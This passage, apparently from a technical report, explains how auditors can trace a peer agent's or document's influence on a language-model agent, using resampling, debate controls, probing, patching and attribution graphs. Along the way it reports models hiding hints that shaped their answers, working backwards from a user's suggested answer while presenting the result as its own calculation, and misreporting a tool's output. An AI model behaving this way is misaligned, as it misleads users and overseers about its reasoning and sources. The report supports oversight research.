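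The likely explanation is that a handwritten sentence doesn't fit the surrounding text, so the model ignores it or soon contradicts it. In the blackmail test, Macar and colleagues found no visible reaction to 24.5% of handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. The resampled sentences may also have been more specific to the situation, which could make them more persuasive regardless of who wrote them. Either way, a weak response to a handwritten edit is poor evidence that a thought didn't matter. If an auditor changes the analyst's note to "A's outages were stable" while R is still in the context, the analyst may correct the note.

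### How a hint gradually changes the reasoning

Resampling can also show when a source affects the reasoning. The hint experiments showed that models often don't mention hints that changed their answers. Macar and colleagues chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B at least ten percentage points more likely to pick a particular wrong answer. For each question, they selected one chain of reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the question, kept only the first sentence of the reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

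The model gave the hinted answer more often as Macar and colleagues kept more of the reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused most of it. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly changes many choices along the way, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

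Some of this increase would occur without any hint, because the experiment used reasoning chosen for ending in the hinted answer. Reasoning that reaches answer B will usually make B more likely as a model reads more of it. A fairer comparison would use reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The drop in "Wait" is better evidence of nudging because it compares hinted and unhinted reasoning in general. Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, which compared the effects of reasoning written with and without a hint, also supports the idea that a hint can affect an answer through reasoning that never mentions it.

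If P's message influenced the analyst in this way, no single sentence would show it. The analyst might look up outages before prices, spend longer on A's faults than on other suppliers', and not ask whether eight outages is a lot. Each step would look reasonable, and the stated reason could come entirely from R.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. They changed only the name on each résumé, so that it suggested either a Black woman or a White man. Reasoning in such tests almost never mentions ethnicity or gender, but the name affected which other points came up, such as whether the candidate was overqualified. Across eight résumés, these differences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. That figure comes from a regression, which can't fully separate points that shaped the decision from sentences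 that only stated it. The link was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

A reader could trace the reason "overqualified" to the applicant's work history, which does support it. Researchers can see the influence of the applicant's name only by changing the name and comparing many runs.

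## Telling a peer's influence from independent agreement

Suppose the analyst and P both conclude that Supplier A is unreliable. The analyst may have copied P's conclusion, or P's argument may have persuaded it. Both agents may have relied on R. Or each may have reached the conclusion alone, perhaps because the model they share picked up a low opinion of A in training. The final messages could look the same in all four cases, but the cases predict different results when an auditor changes what the agents read and reruns them many times. This table shows how often the analyst would still call A unreliable, assuming in the first two rows that P had relied on R:

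| Why they agree | Without P's message | With P's conclusion but not its argument | With R removed before either agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst copied P's conclusion | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| P's argument persuaded the analyst | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Both relied on R | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Each reached the conclusion alone | Often | Often | Often |

Real cases often mix these causes and give results in between.

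Agents independently reach the same conclusion more often than people would. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all built on the same model, that came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them each created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop".

A shared document can be just as misleading. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed, and acceptance of a rumor stayed above 50% whether the group took a majority vote or used a judge who reviewed the reports and could read the original material. As agents summarize each other's reports, their agreement may become easier to see than their common source.

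### A control without peers

An agent that changes its answer after reading a peer's might have changed it anyway. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral et al., 2026) tests for this with a reflection control. Three copies of a model answer a question separately. In the debate condition, each copy then reads the others' latest responses along with its own and answers again, for three rounds. In the reflection condition, the copies get the same prompts for the same number of rounds, but without the others' responses. The difference between the conditions estimates what the peers contributed.

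The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and the 2,400 questions covered knowledge, moral judgment and safety. Batra and colleagues chose small open models because they also wanted to intervene on attention and activations. Larger models, mixed groups and other debate formats could give quite different rates.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar control on a larger model in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They took questions on which five GPT-4o agents disagreed and asked each agent to answer again. The agents changed 37% of their answers when they only reconsidered, and 47% when they saw their peers' answers. Without the control, the whole 47% would seem to be due to the peers.

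Among the answers that stayed the same in the control, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw what its peers had chosen. This figure probably overstates peer influence somewhat, because an agent that keeps its answer in one control run might change it in the next. On another set of questions, three identical calls to GPT-4o disagreed in 22.4% of pairs. The control also has to use the same instruction as the debate, because the wording affects how often answers change. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

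Removing the peers' responses also shortens the prompt, which could affect the answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, added a third condition in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. If the unrelated reasoning changes as many answers as the peers' real messages do, the content of those messages probably isn't the cause. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that agents conformed at high rates when they read only two peers, so even a small group needs these controls.

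In the supplier case, suppose the analyst first approves A and then gets an instruction to reconsider. It rejects A in 40 of 50 reruns with P's message and in 25 of 50 without it, so the message raises the rejection rate by 30 percentage points. If the message never prevents a rejection, it made the difference in about 15 of the 40 rejections, and the rest would have happened anyway. The auditor still can't tell whether the message made the difference in the original run.

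### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Batra and colleagues then tested whether the agents' written reasoning had produced their new answers. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted all the reasoning it had written in that round, and made it answer at once. The agent had read its peers' messages but had written nothing since. They counted how often this forced answer matched the one that the agent had eventually given:

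| Model | Changed answers already fixed in debate | Changed answers already fixed in reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Agents change their answers on different questions in debate and in reflection, so the two columns cover different mixes of questions. But the gap remained when Batra and colleagues compared the conditions question by question. It was 40.9 percentage points for Qwen, 15.6 for Llama and 35.9 for Gemma.

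"Fixed" slightly overstates this result, because the test records the option with the highest probability even if it is barely ahead. The agents also drew their answers at random from the model's probabilities, so some of the changes in reflection were probably chance draws that no early test could predict. These would lower the reflection figures even if agents did not reason more carefully when alone.

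Two further controls on Qwen replaced the reasoning with other text. Repeating "Let me work through this carefully" left the gap between debate and reflection at 47 points. Reasoning about a different question cut it to 4.6 points. Most of that reduction came from reflection, where the match rate rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, while the rate in debate fell from 65.4% to 52.6%. Perhaps the unrelated reasoning weakened the previous answer's influence on the agent, making a change more likely in both conditions.

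For about half to two thirds of the changed answers in debate, the agent would have given the new answer without writing any reasoning. For the rest, the written reasoning may have made a difference. Reasoning seldom reversed an immediate switch. When agents kept their previous answer, the forced answer, given without reasoning, already matched it in 97% to 99% of cases.

A reason that an agent writes after such a switch can be true and well supported without having led to the decision. The analyst might decide against A as soon as it reads P's message, then search R for a reason and write "because its outages doubled last quarter". The reason would come from R even though P's message caused the rejection. An auditor can check for this by stopping the analyst right after it reads P's message, forcing a decision, and repeating the test without the message.

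### The peer's answer and the peer's reasoning

The reasoning an agent reads can matter even when the reasoning it writes doesn't. Batra and colleagues looked at agents that had answered X and had at least one peer that answered Y. They gave each agent the peers' full messages, only the final-answer lines, only the reasoning, or no peer messages, and measured the margin

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

On Qwen, the answer lines raised the margin by 0.59, the reasoning by 1.31, and the full messages by 1.95. These shifts multiply the odds of Y over X by about 1.8, 3.7 and 7. The reasoning made up 69% of the sum of the two separate effects, 1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31), on Qwen and 60% on Gemma.

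The two effects nearly added up to the full effect on Qwen, but not on the other models. On Gemma their sum exceeded the full effect by 0.43, which suggests that the answer and the reasoning partly duplicate each other, as R and P's message do. On Llama the sum was 0.69 below the full effect, so the two parts had more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. A percentage share is harder to interpret in those cases. The reasoning may also have named the peer's answer before the final line, in which case some of the 69% is due to the answer.

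Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, seem to have found the opposite. In a case study of Qwen2.5-7B reading a persuasive message, each token of the conclusion got an average of 0.63% of the final layer's attention, while each token of the explanation got 0.03%. Confident phrases such as "makes perfect sense" also attracted attention. When the researchers masked the words expressing the conclusion but kept the reasoning, the message no longer persuaded the model.

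The attention figures are averages per token, so an explanation more than 21 times as long as the conclusion would get more attention in total. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that attention is not causal evidence and that masking can remove the text that names the answer.

The masking test measures an effect, but it records only whether the answer flips. Suppose an agent starts with a margin of −1.6, where a negative margin favors its own answer. Using the averages for Qwen, the full message would bring the margin to 0.35, and the agent would switch. The reasoning alone would bring it to −0.29, and the agent would keep its answer. Removing the conclusion would therefore reverse the decision, even though the reasoning supplied most of the shift.

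Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues provides some evidence against a large role for reasoning. Persuasive messages succeeded 46.3% of the time alone and 65.8% of the time when the researchers attached the persuader's hidden thinking. The rate was 62.3% when they replaced that thinking with the same amount of meaningless padding, and 70.9% when they repeated the conclusion instead. But the messages already contained an argument, so this experiment tested the effect of adding more text to it, while Batra and colleagues tested the effect of having an argument at all.

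Hao and colleagues separated length from content more directly. They told models that a peer had chosen a certain wrong answer and varied what came with it. These percentages show how often each model adopted the wrong answer:

| What the peer sent | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer with generic text that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
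| The answer with plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The rates are high partly because the researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. Generic text made two models easier to persuade but made DeepSeek harder to persuade. Reasoning about the actual question was the most persuasive for all three. That reasoning was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, so length may explain part of its advantage, but probably not for DeepSeek. An auditor who suspects that P persuaded the analyst should therefore test P's argument separately from its conclusion, and replace the argument with unrelated text of the same length.

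### Changing the name on the message

The same words can have more or less influence depending on who seems to have written them. In each agent's prompt, Batra and colleagues swapped the text labeled as the agent's own previous response with the text labeled as a peer's, without changing the wording of either. Labeling a text as the agent's own shifted the margin towards that text's answer by 0.75 on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma, which multiplies the odds by 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt without changing its label shifted the margin by no more than 0.03 in either direction.

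So if the harness saves P's message among the analyst's own notes without P's name, the analyst may give the claim more weight than it did when the claim was attributed to P.

Batra and colleagues also added a description of the peer. It was either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The margin towards the peer's answer changed as follows:

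| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of ordinary person, record unknown | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Strong record instead of poor, ordinary person | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

Track record mattered more than status in every model, although status also mattered a good deal to Gemma. The prompt only described the track record and gave no proof that it was real. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a claimed source changes the weight of evidence even when the transcript doesn't authenticate the source. An auditor who reruns the analyst therefore has to keep the sender's name and description unchanged. Removing "P, 95% accurate on supplier reports" along with the message tests their combined effect. To separate the effects,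 the auditor can keep the message and change only the description.

### Effective independent voters

If three agents agree, a manager may want to know how many independent opinions that amounts to. Score each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between two agents' scores across many questions. If each score has variance σ², the average of *k* equally correlated scores has variance σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k, while the average of *n* independent scores has variance σ² / n. Setting these equal gives

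n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

which for three agents is n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ). If their scores are uncorrelated, they count as three voters. A correlation of 0.25 reduces them to 3 / 1.5 = 2, and a correlation of 1 reduces them to one.

Batra and colleagues ran some debates for twelve rounds. On questions where the three agents had initially disagreed, they were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.90 to 0.97 in debate and 0.21 to 0.38 in reflection.

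The gap is smaller if the easy questions are included, because agents that never communicate also tend to be right or wrong together. On all questions with a reference answer, three rounds of debate left 1.07 voters for each model, while reflection left between 1.27 and 1.62. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which judged the same pairs of responses separately. By the same formula, the three models count as 1.41 voters. A low *n* therefore doesn't prove that agents communicated, and an auditor needs the reflection control to see how much of the correlation came from communication.

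A low *n* doesn't mean that the debate did harm either, since *n* also falls towards 1 when one agent has a good argument, the others accept it and all three become right together. In Batra and colleagues' three-round debates, however, accuracy was only 1.2 percentage points higher than in a vote on the initial answers for Qwen and Gemma, with no clear gain for Llama. Unanimous wrong answers were more common than with reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma. When two agents initially agreed against the third and all three ended up agreeing, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

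Counting several reports from one source as a single report can understate the evidence, unless the reports are copies. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this method on artificial cases with a known correct probability. Each case had two sources with three reports each, and every report was right 65% of the time. When all three reports from a source agreed, they were worth 3 independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.70 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if the reports were copies. The voter formula gives 3, 1.88, 1.36 and 1, so it is only an approximation here.

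Telling models to count each source once made some of them less accurate when the reports' errors were unrelated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 of these cases, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction in these cases, but it did better when the reports were copies.

Counting R once could discard some evidence in the supplier case too. If both agents read R's table separately, their agreement is some evidence that neither misread it, though it can't reveal a typo in the table.

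### When a peer restates the evidence

P's message is also more than a neutral copy of R's figures. In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026) studied groups of agents that all had the same general information. Some agents also held facts that no other agent had. The shared information pointed to a wrong answer or to no answer, and the group could find the right answer only by combining the private facts. When an agent mentioned one of its private facts, the researchers' software sent the original sentence to the agents that lacked it, without the sender's reasoning or answer.

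In a further test, replacing the original sentence stating a fact with the sender's own restatement lowered the groups' accuracy by 35 to 51 percentage points. A neutral paraphrase by a language model lowered it by at most 2 points, so rewording alone doesn't explain the loss. Between 59% and 73% of the restatements came from agents that were arguing for a wrong answer at the time. Many also repeated information the receiving agent already had, which presented the case for the wrong answer again alongside the new fact.

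Accuracy fell similarly when agents received the senders' full reasoning and answers along with the original sentences. In groups of 16, Qwen3-8B dropped from 88% to 44% and Olmo-3-7B from 88% to 54%. Even without debate, a single agent became less accurate on two of the three sets of tasks when it read each piece of shared information eight times.

These are small models, but stronger ones also have trouble combining private facts. In Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents using the best model chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Single agents with all the facts were nearly always right. Anthropic says its models understand that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but don't act on this unless prompted.

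A restatement can also be less persuasive than the original. Zhao and colleagues had one model persuade a second, which then tried to persuade a third. In one chain, the first model succeeded 54.2% of the time when it addressed the third directly, but 19.6% through the intermediary. In another, the success rate was slightly higher through the intermediary (65.5%) than directly (63.9%). An auditor therefore can't estimate how much R influences an agent through P from how much it influences an agent that reads it directly.

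If the analyst changed its mind after reading P's message, the auditor can rerun it with a neutral paraphrase of R's figures in place of the message. If the analyst still rejects A, the figures were enough to change its mind. If it doesn't, P's framing, stated conclusion or name also mattered, and the auditor can put these back one at a time to find out which.

### Adoption curves and lasting consensus

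Several peers can also have an effect that none of them would have alone. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how the chance of adopting a claim depends on the number of peers that accept it. They gave a model a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, stated that *k* of its 10 peers had accepted it, and asked for one word, ADOPT or DECLINE. From the two words' logits they computed

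p(adopt | k) = 1 / (1 + exp(logit of DECLINE − logit of ADOPT))

As *k* rose, this probability followed an S-shaped curve. The formula produces such a curve whenever the gap between the logits grows steadily, so the shape is weak evidence of how the model weighs its peers. The threshold, the value of *k* at which the probability passes 50%, is more informative. For a plausible forecast, Qwen2.5-3B's threshold was 3 peers when they were described as experts and 9.4 when they were described as unreliable.

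The prompt had a large effect on these thresholds. The standard prompt included the line "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too". The model never adopted the claim when the prompt described it as skeptical, and needed only one peer to accept the claim when the prompt described it as credulous. The auditor would therefore have to measure the analyst's threshold using the analyst's real prompt.

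Banerjee and Moghaddas then simulated groups of 30 agents that responded to their neighbors' beliefs. They gradually added agents that always believed the claim, then removed them the same way. It took many such agents to spread an implausible claim, but once everyone had adopted it, the rest of the group kept believing it after those agents were removed. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. It also appeared with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and with claims about commute times. The agents saw only how many peers believed the claim, with no arguments or evidence against it, so a group that can check a document might recover more easily.

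A belief can persist in a group after its original source is removed, an effect called hysteresis, so an auditor who looks too late may miss the source. Suppose P persuades two agents that A is unreliable, they persuade others, and the analyst hears it from everyone. Deleting P's message by then would change nothing, so to measure the message's total effect, the auditor has to restart the group from before P sent it and run it without the message. The auditor would need more than one rerun because, near the tipping point, the same claim sometimes spread to most of the simulated group and sometimes died out under identical conditions.

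## Finding the route from a source to the answer inside the model

Deleting P's message and rerunning the analyst shows whether the message affected the answer, but not how. An auditor who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can examine the computation itself. This might show whether the message affected the answer directly or through text that the analyst wrote later. It might also help determine whether a fact came from a document or from the model's training when ablation can't.

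### How information moves between tokens

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of thousands of numbers, called a *state*, for each token in the context. The state starts as the token's embedding and changes as it passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). In each layer, attention heads read the states of earlier tokens and add information from them to the current token's state. A block of artificial neurons, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each state separately and adds the result to that state. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's state into probabilities for the next token.

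Attention heads are the only parts of an ordinary transformer that carry information from one token to another. If the "8" in R affected the word "doubled", heads must have carried information from one to the other, perhaps in several steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, sometimes stored important information at line breaks and punctuation marks. The analyst's model might likewise collect the outage figures at the line break after R's table, and heads might then carry them from there to later words.

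### Probing, knockout and patching

*Probing* tests whether a state contains some piece of information:

1. Collect examples with a known property, such as messages from peers with good and bad track records.
2. Run the model on them and record the state *h* at a chosen layer and token.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict the property from the state. The usual choice is p = σ(w · h + b), where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result to a probability.
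4. Test the classifier on new examples.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Batra and colleagues could read from Qwen3.5-9B's internal state whether the prompt described a peer as a professor or as an ordinary member of the public. The probe's AUROC was 0.85, meaning it ranked a random professor case above a random ordinary one 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet their debate experiments showed that this description hardly affected Qwen's answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge care about what the presence of information proves in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals.

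A probe can also score well without detecting the concept it was trained to find. Batra and colleagues trained probes for moral concepts and emotions, then trained others on shuffled labels, from which they could learn nothing real about either. At Qwen's best layer, one in ten of the shuffled-label probes still separated moral questions from knowledge questions with an AUROC above 0.93, because the states in a debate differ so much by topic. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's score with the scores of probes trained on shuffled labels.

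*Attention knockout* cuts chosen links between tokens. Before a head converts its scores into attention weights, software sets the scores for those links to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The text stays the same, and the auditor measures how the probability of the answer changes. A change shows that the model used information carried by those links. Unlike deletion, knockout can be selective. For example, the auditor could block attention to R from the words of the analyst's final sentence but not from the analyst's note, which would test whether the sentence drew on R directly.

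*Patching* replaces a state with one from another run. To trace the figure in R, the auditor would:

1. Run the model on the real context, in which R's last figure is 8 (the recipient run), and on a copy in which that figure is 4 (the donor run).
2. Run the real context again, but replace the state at the figure's token in one layer with the state from the donor run.
3. Let the remaining layers continue, and compute

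recovery = (m_patched − m_recipient) / (m_donor − m_recipient)

where *m* is the log-probability of "doubled" in each run. A recovery of 1 means that changing this one state had the same effect as changing the figure in the text. Recovery falls to zero once later tokens have read everything they will take from that position, so repeating the test layer by layer shows when the information moved on.

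Patching tests whether a model uses an internal state, but the result can be trivial if the patch comes too late in the computation. Batra and colleagues swapped states at the last token in the last layer between prompts that described the peer differently. The model computes its answer from that state, so the full swap was bound to reproduce most of the donor prompt's answer, and its effects match those of changing the description itself. A more informative variant rescaled the state differences for track record and status to the same size. The change in track record still had about four times the effect of the change in status on Qwen, and 1.4 times on Gemma.

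Both interventions also inherit ablation's difficulty with redundant sources such as R and P's message.

### Did the model read the fact or remember it?

In the Berlin example, the document and the model's training both contain the answer. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell which of the two a model relied on. To get examples with a known origin, they made sure that only one was available:

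1. Take a Wikipedia passage and a named entity in it, such as a person or a town.
2. Test in three ways whether the model can name the entity without the passage. A single success counts as knowing it.
3. If the model knows the entity, remove every mention of it from the passage, so that the model has to recall it. If not, leave the name in and remove a different entity, so that both kinds of passage have something missing.
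4. Add an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, let the model complete it, and record its states.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. A linear probe that combined all the layers scored an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the completion and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some but not most of the result.

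The probes also transferred to two other sets of questions, with accuracies of 0.92 to more than 0.99. In one set, every answer came from a passage, and in the other, there were no passages and the model had to remember every answer, so a probe that detected only whether the prompt contained a passage would have scored perfectly on both. Brink and colleagues tested for this by pairing questions that a model could answer from memory with unrelated passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory.

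A harder test used unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and a small neural network's fell to 0.54, close to guessing. Some of these apparent errors may be correct, since a model can pick up a name from an irrelevant sentence. The linear probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 on prompts that contradicted what the model knew, although it had not been trained on such conflicts. An earlier probe scored 0.64 to 0.76 on these prompts.

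When a relevant passage and the model's memory could each supply the answer, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage. Auditors most want to resolve this case, but it is also the one where nobody knows the right label. In the training examples, the model never had both sources available for the same fact, so the probe may be detecting that a relevant passage contains the answer rather than that the model relied on it.

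In the supplier case, such a probe might show whether a company's name came from the context. It isn't designed for a claim such as "outages doubled", which has no named entity, and it wouldn't distinguish R from P's message. Brink and colleagues also note that each model needs its own probe.

### Copying heads and paraphrased reasons

Some attention heads specialize in copying words from the context. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, studied them by hiding a short piece of text, the "needle", in a long document and asking the model to repeat it. A head counts as a retrieval head at a given step if it meets two conditions:

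- The token it attends to most is inside the needle.
- The model's next token is identical to that one.

Earlier researchers had made fixed lists of the heads that do this most often. Lin and colleagues found that the active heads change from one token to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 were active at a time, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. When they disabled whichever heads were active at each step, the model failed to retrieve the needle in nearly every case. Disabling the same number of heads from the fixed list, or the same number chosen at random, did much less damage. This result is partly built into the method, since they let the model choose its next token first and then disabled the heads that had pointed to it. Still, it shows that the model needed these heads, and that an auditor who watches only a fixed list will miss many of them.

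By definition, a retrieval head can account only for a token that also appears in the source. A head that attends to "doubled" in P's message as the analyst writes "doubled" counts as a retrieval head. R contains only "4" and "8", so no head could count as copying "doubled" from R, even if the model worked out the doubling from R's figures. A search for retrieval heads is therefore biased towards sources with similar wording, just as a comparison of texts is.

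Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, looked for heads and MLPs that respond to a source whether or not the model copies its words. They first removed each sentence of the context in turn and picked the one whose removal changed the model's output the most. They then translated the output of every head and every MLP into probabilities for the next token, with and without that sentence. To measure the difference between the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

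JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

This measure ranges from zero, when P and Q are identical, to one bit. In one example, a small Qwen model was given a text saying that mosquitoes have "a pair of wings" and answered, "A mosquito has two wings." Removing the sentence about the wings affected the word "two" the most, although that sentence didn't contain the word. In the upper layers, the probabilities of the right words rose noticeably after the MLPs. Plausibly, heads bring over the information and MLPs help turn it into the model's own words, as might happen when an analyst turns "4" and "8" into "doubled".

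The heads that responded most were mainly in the higher layers, and the MLPs that responded most were mainly in the intermediate and higher layers. The method may exaggerate this pattern because it treats each part's output as if it were ready to become a word, which is less true in early layers. Li and colleagues checked their choice by disabling the ten highest-ranked heads, which changed the responses by 2.23 on their measure. Disabling ten random heads changed them by 1.53, but that figure varied by 0.76, so some random sets probably had as much effect as the highest-ranked heads.

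Researchers can also easily misjudge what a head does. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reran experiments on prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Earlier researchers had found heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that favored the remembered fact, and had suggested that these heads suppress false statements. But Campregher and colleagues found that strengthening the heads also made the models less likely to repeat true statements from the prompt, so the heads appear to suppress copying in general. The heads' behavior also varied by subject, especially in the larger model.

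In these experiments, multiplying the heads' attention to the planted word made the models repeat it less often. A head that attends strongly to P's message could therefore be reducing the message's effect on the answer, which is another reason not to treat attention weights as a measure of influence.

### How a peer's message reaches the answer

Batra and colleagues used knockout to find the route by which peers change an agent's answer in a debate. They blocked attention to the peers' messages, measured the same margin *m* between the peers' answer and the agent's own as in their other tests, and computed

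share removed = [m(normal) − m(blocked)] / [m(normal) − m(filler)]

In the filler condition, neutral text of the same length replaces the messages. A share of 100% means that blocking attention to the messages had as much effect as replacing them.

| Model | Layers that software can block | Share removed by a complete block |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 of 32 | 132% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42 of 42 | 117% |
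| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 of 32 | 80% |

A share can exceed 100% because the numerator comes from blocking attention to the messages and the denominator comes from replacing them with filler. Suppose the margin is 1 with the messages, −1 with filler and −1.64 with attention blocked. Blocking lowers the margin by 2.64, which is 132% of the 2-point drop from filler. Blocking probably has the larger effect because it forces the heads to put all their attention on the remaining text, including the agent's own earlier answer, whereas they can still attend to filler. In a separate test, blocking part of that earlier answer increased the peers' effect by 14% on Qwen and 20% on Gemma, which fits this explanation. Batra and colleagues interpret any share above 100% as the whole effect.

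Blocking only the last token before the answer from attending to the peers' messages removed no more than about 20% to 30% of their influence. The large effects came from blocking every token after the messages, so the tokens between the messages and the answer must have carried most of the information. An auditor who looked only at the attention from the analyst's final sentence to P's message could therefore miss most of that message's influence.

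Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid model with eight ordinary attention layers and 24 recurrent layers. A recurrent layer reads the context in order and updates a running summary at every token. By the time the model answers, P's message is mixed into this summary with everything else, so there is no separate link to cut. The 20% that survived the block presumably traveled this way. Attention records cover only a quarter of the model's layers, so an auditor who relied on them would underestimate P's influence.

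Batra and colleagues also used patching, which doesn't depend on blocking attention. They swapped the states at the words describing a peer's track record. At layer 12 of 32, this recovered 24% of the description's effect on Qwen but only 3% on Llama, so information was still moving to later tokens in Qwen at a layer where it had already moved in Llama. The result is consistent with a different route but doesn't show that the information passed through the recurrent layers. Swapping the running summary would test this more directly. The comparison also covers only three models, and Barez and colleagues list methods for models other than transformers among the field's open problems.

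### Attribution graphs

Knockout and patching test a route that the auditor already suspects. An *attribution graph* is an attempt to map the routes without a prior guess. Lindsey and colleagues made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku as follows:

1. Train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the second network uses 30 million *features*, few of which are active at once. Many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas.
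2. Run both networks on a prompt. Add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and keep the original model's attention weights fixed.
3. Compute how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, and draw these effects as links.
4. Remove weak links and combine related features into groups by hand.
5. Suppress a group of features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

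The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

In another example, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, and when the user suggested a different answer, the model's steps led to that answer instead. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine, the graph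 showed a real calculation, and the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

Similarly, if P concludes that A is unreliable, an analyst might look for whichever figures make that true and present them as the start of P's argument.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 applies attribution graphs to a false claim about a source. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Some of the features active in the episode related to deception, so the researchers suspected that the model was misleading the user on purpose. The graph suggested instead that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question. When the model wrote its report, attention to the tool's output favored 492, but attention to the earlier computation outweighed it.

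The model therefore named the tool as the source of an answer it had worked out itself. A log would show the mismatch between 492 and 491 but not where 491 came from. However, Anthropic doesn't describe suppressing either route to confirm this explanation. Features related to deception were also active after the model wrote 491, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model then recognized its report as misleading.

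### What the graphs leave out

Because the graphs keep the attention weights fixed, they can show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't explain why the model used the user's hint at all. This is a serious gap for the supplier case, where a graph might show that "doubled" came from P's message but not why the model took it from there instead of working it out from R.

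Fixing attention can reverse the result of an experiment. In one case, Claude began to answer a harmful request, then stopped with a sentence starting "However". Suppressing the features that mark a new sentence made Claude refuse directly when attention was fixed, but continue to comply when attention could change.

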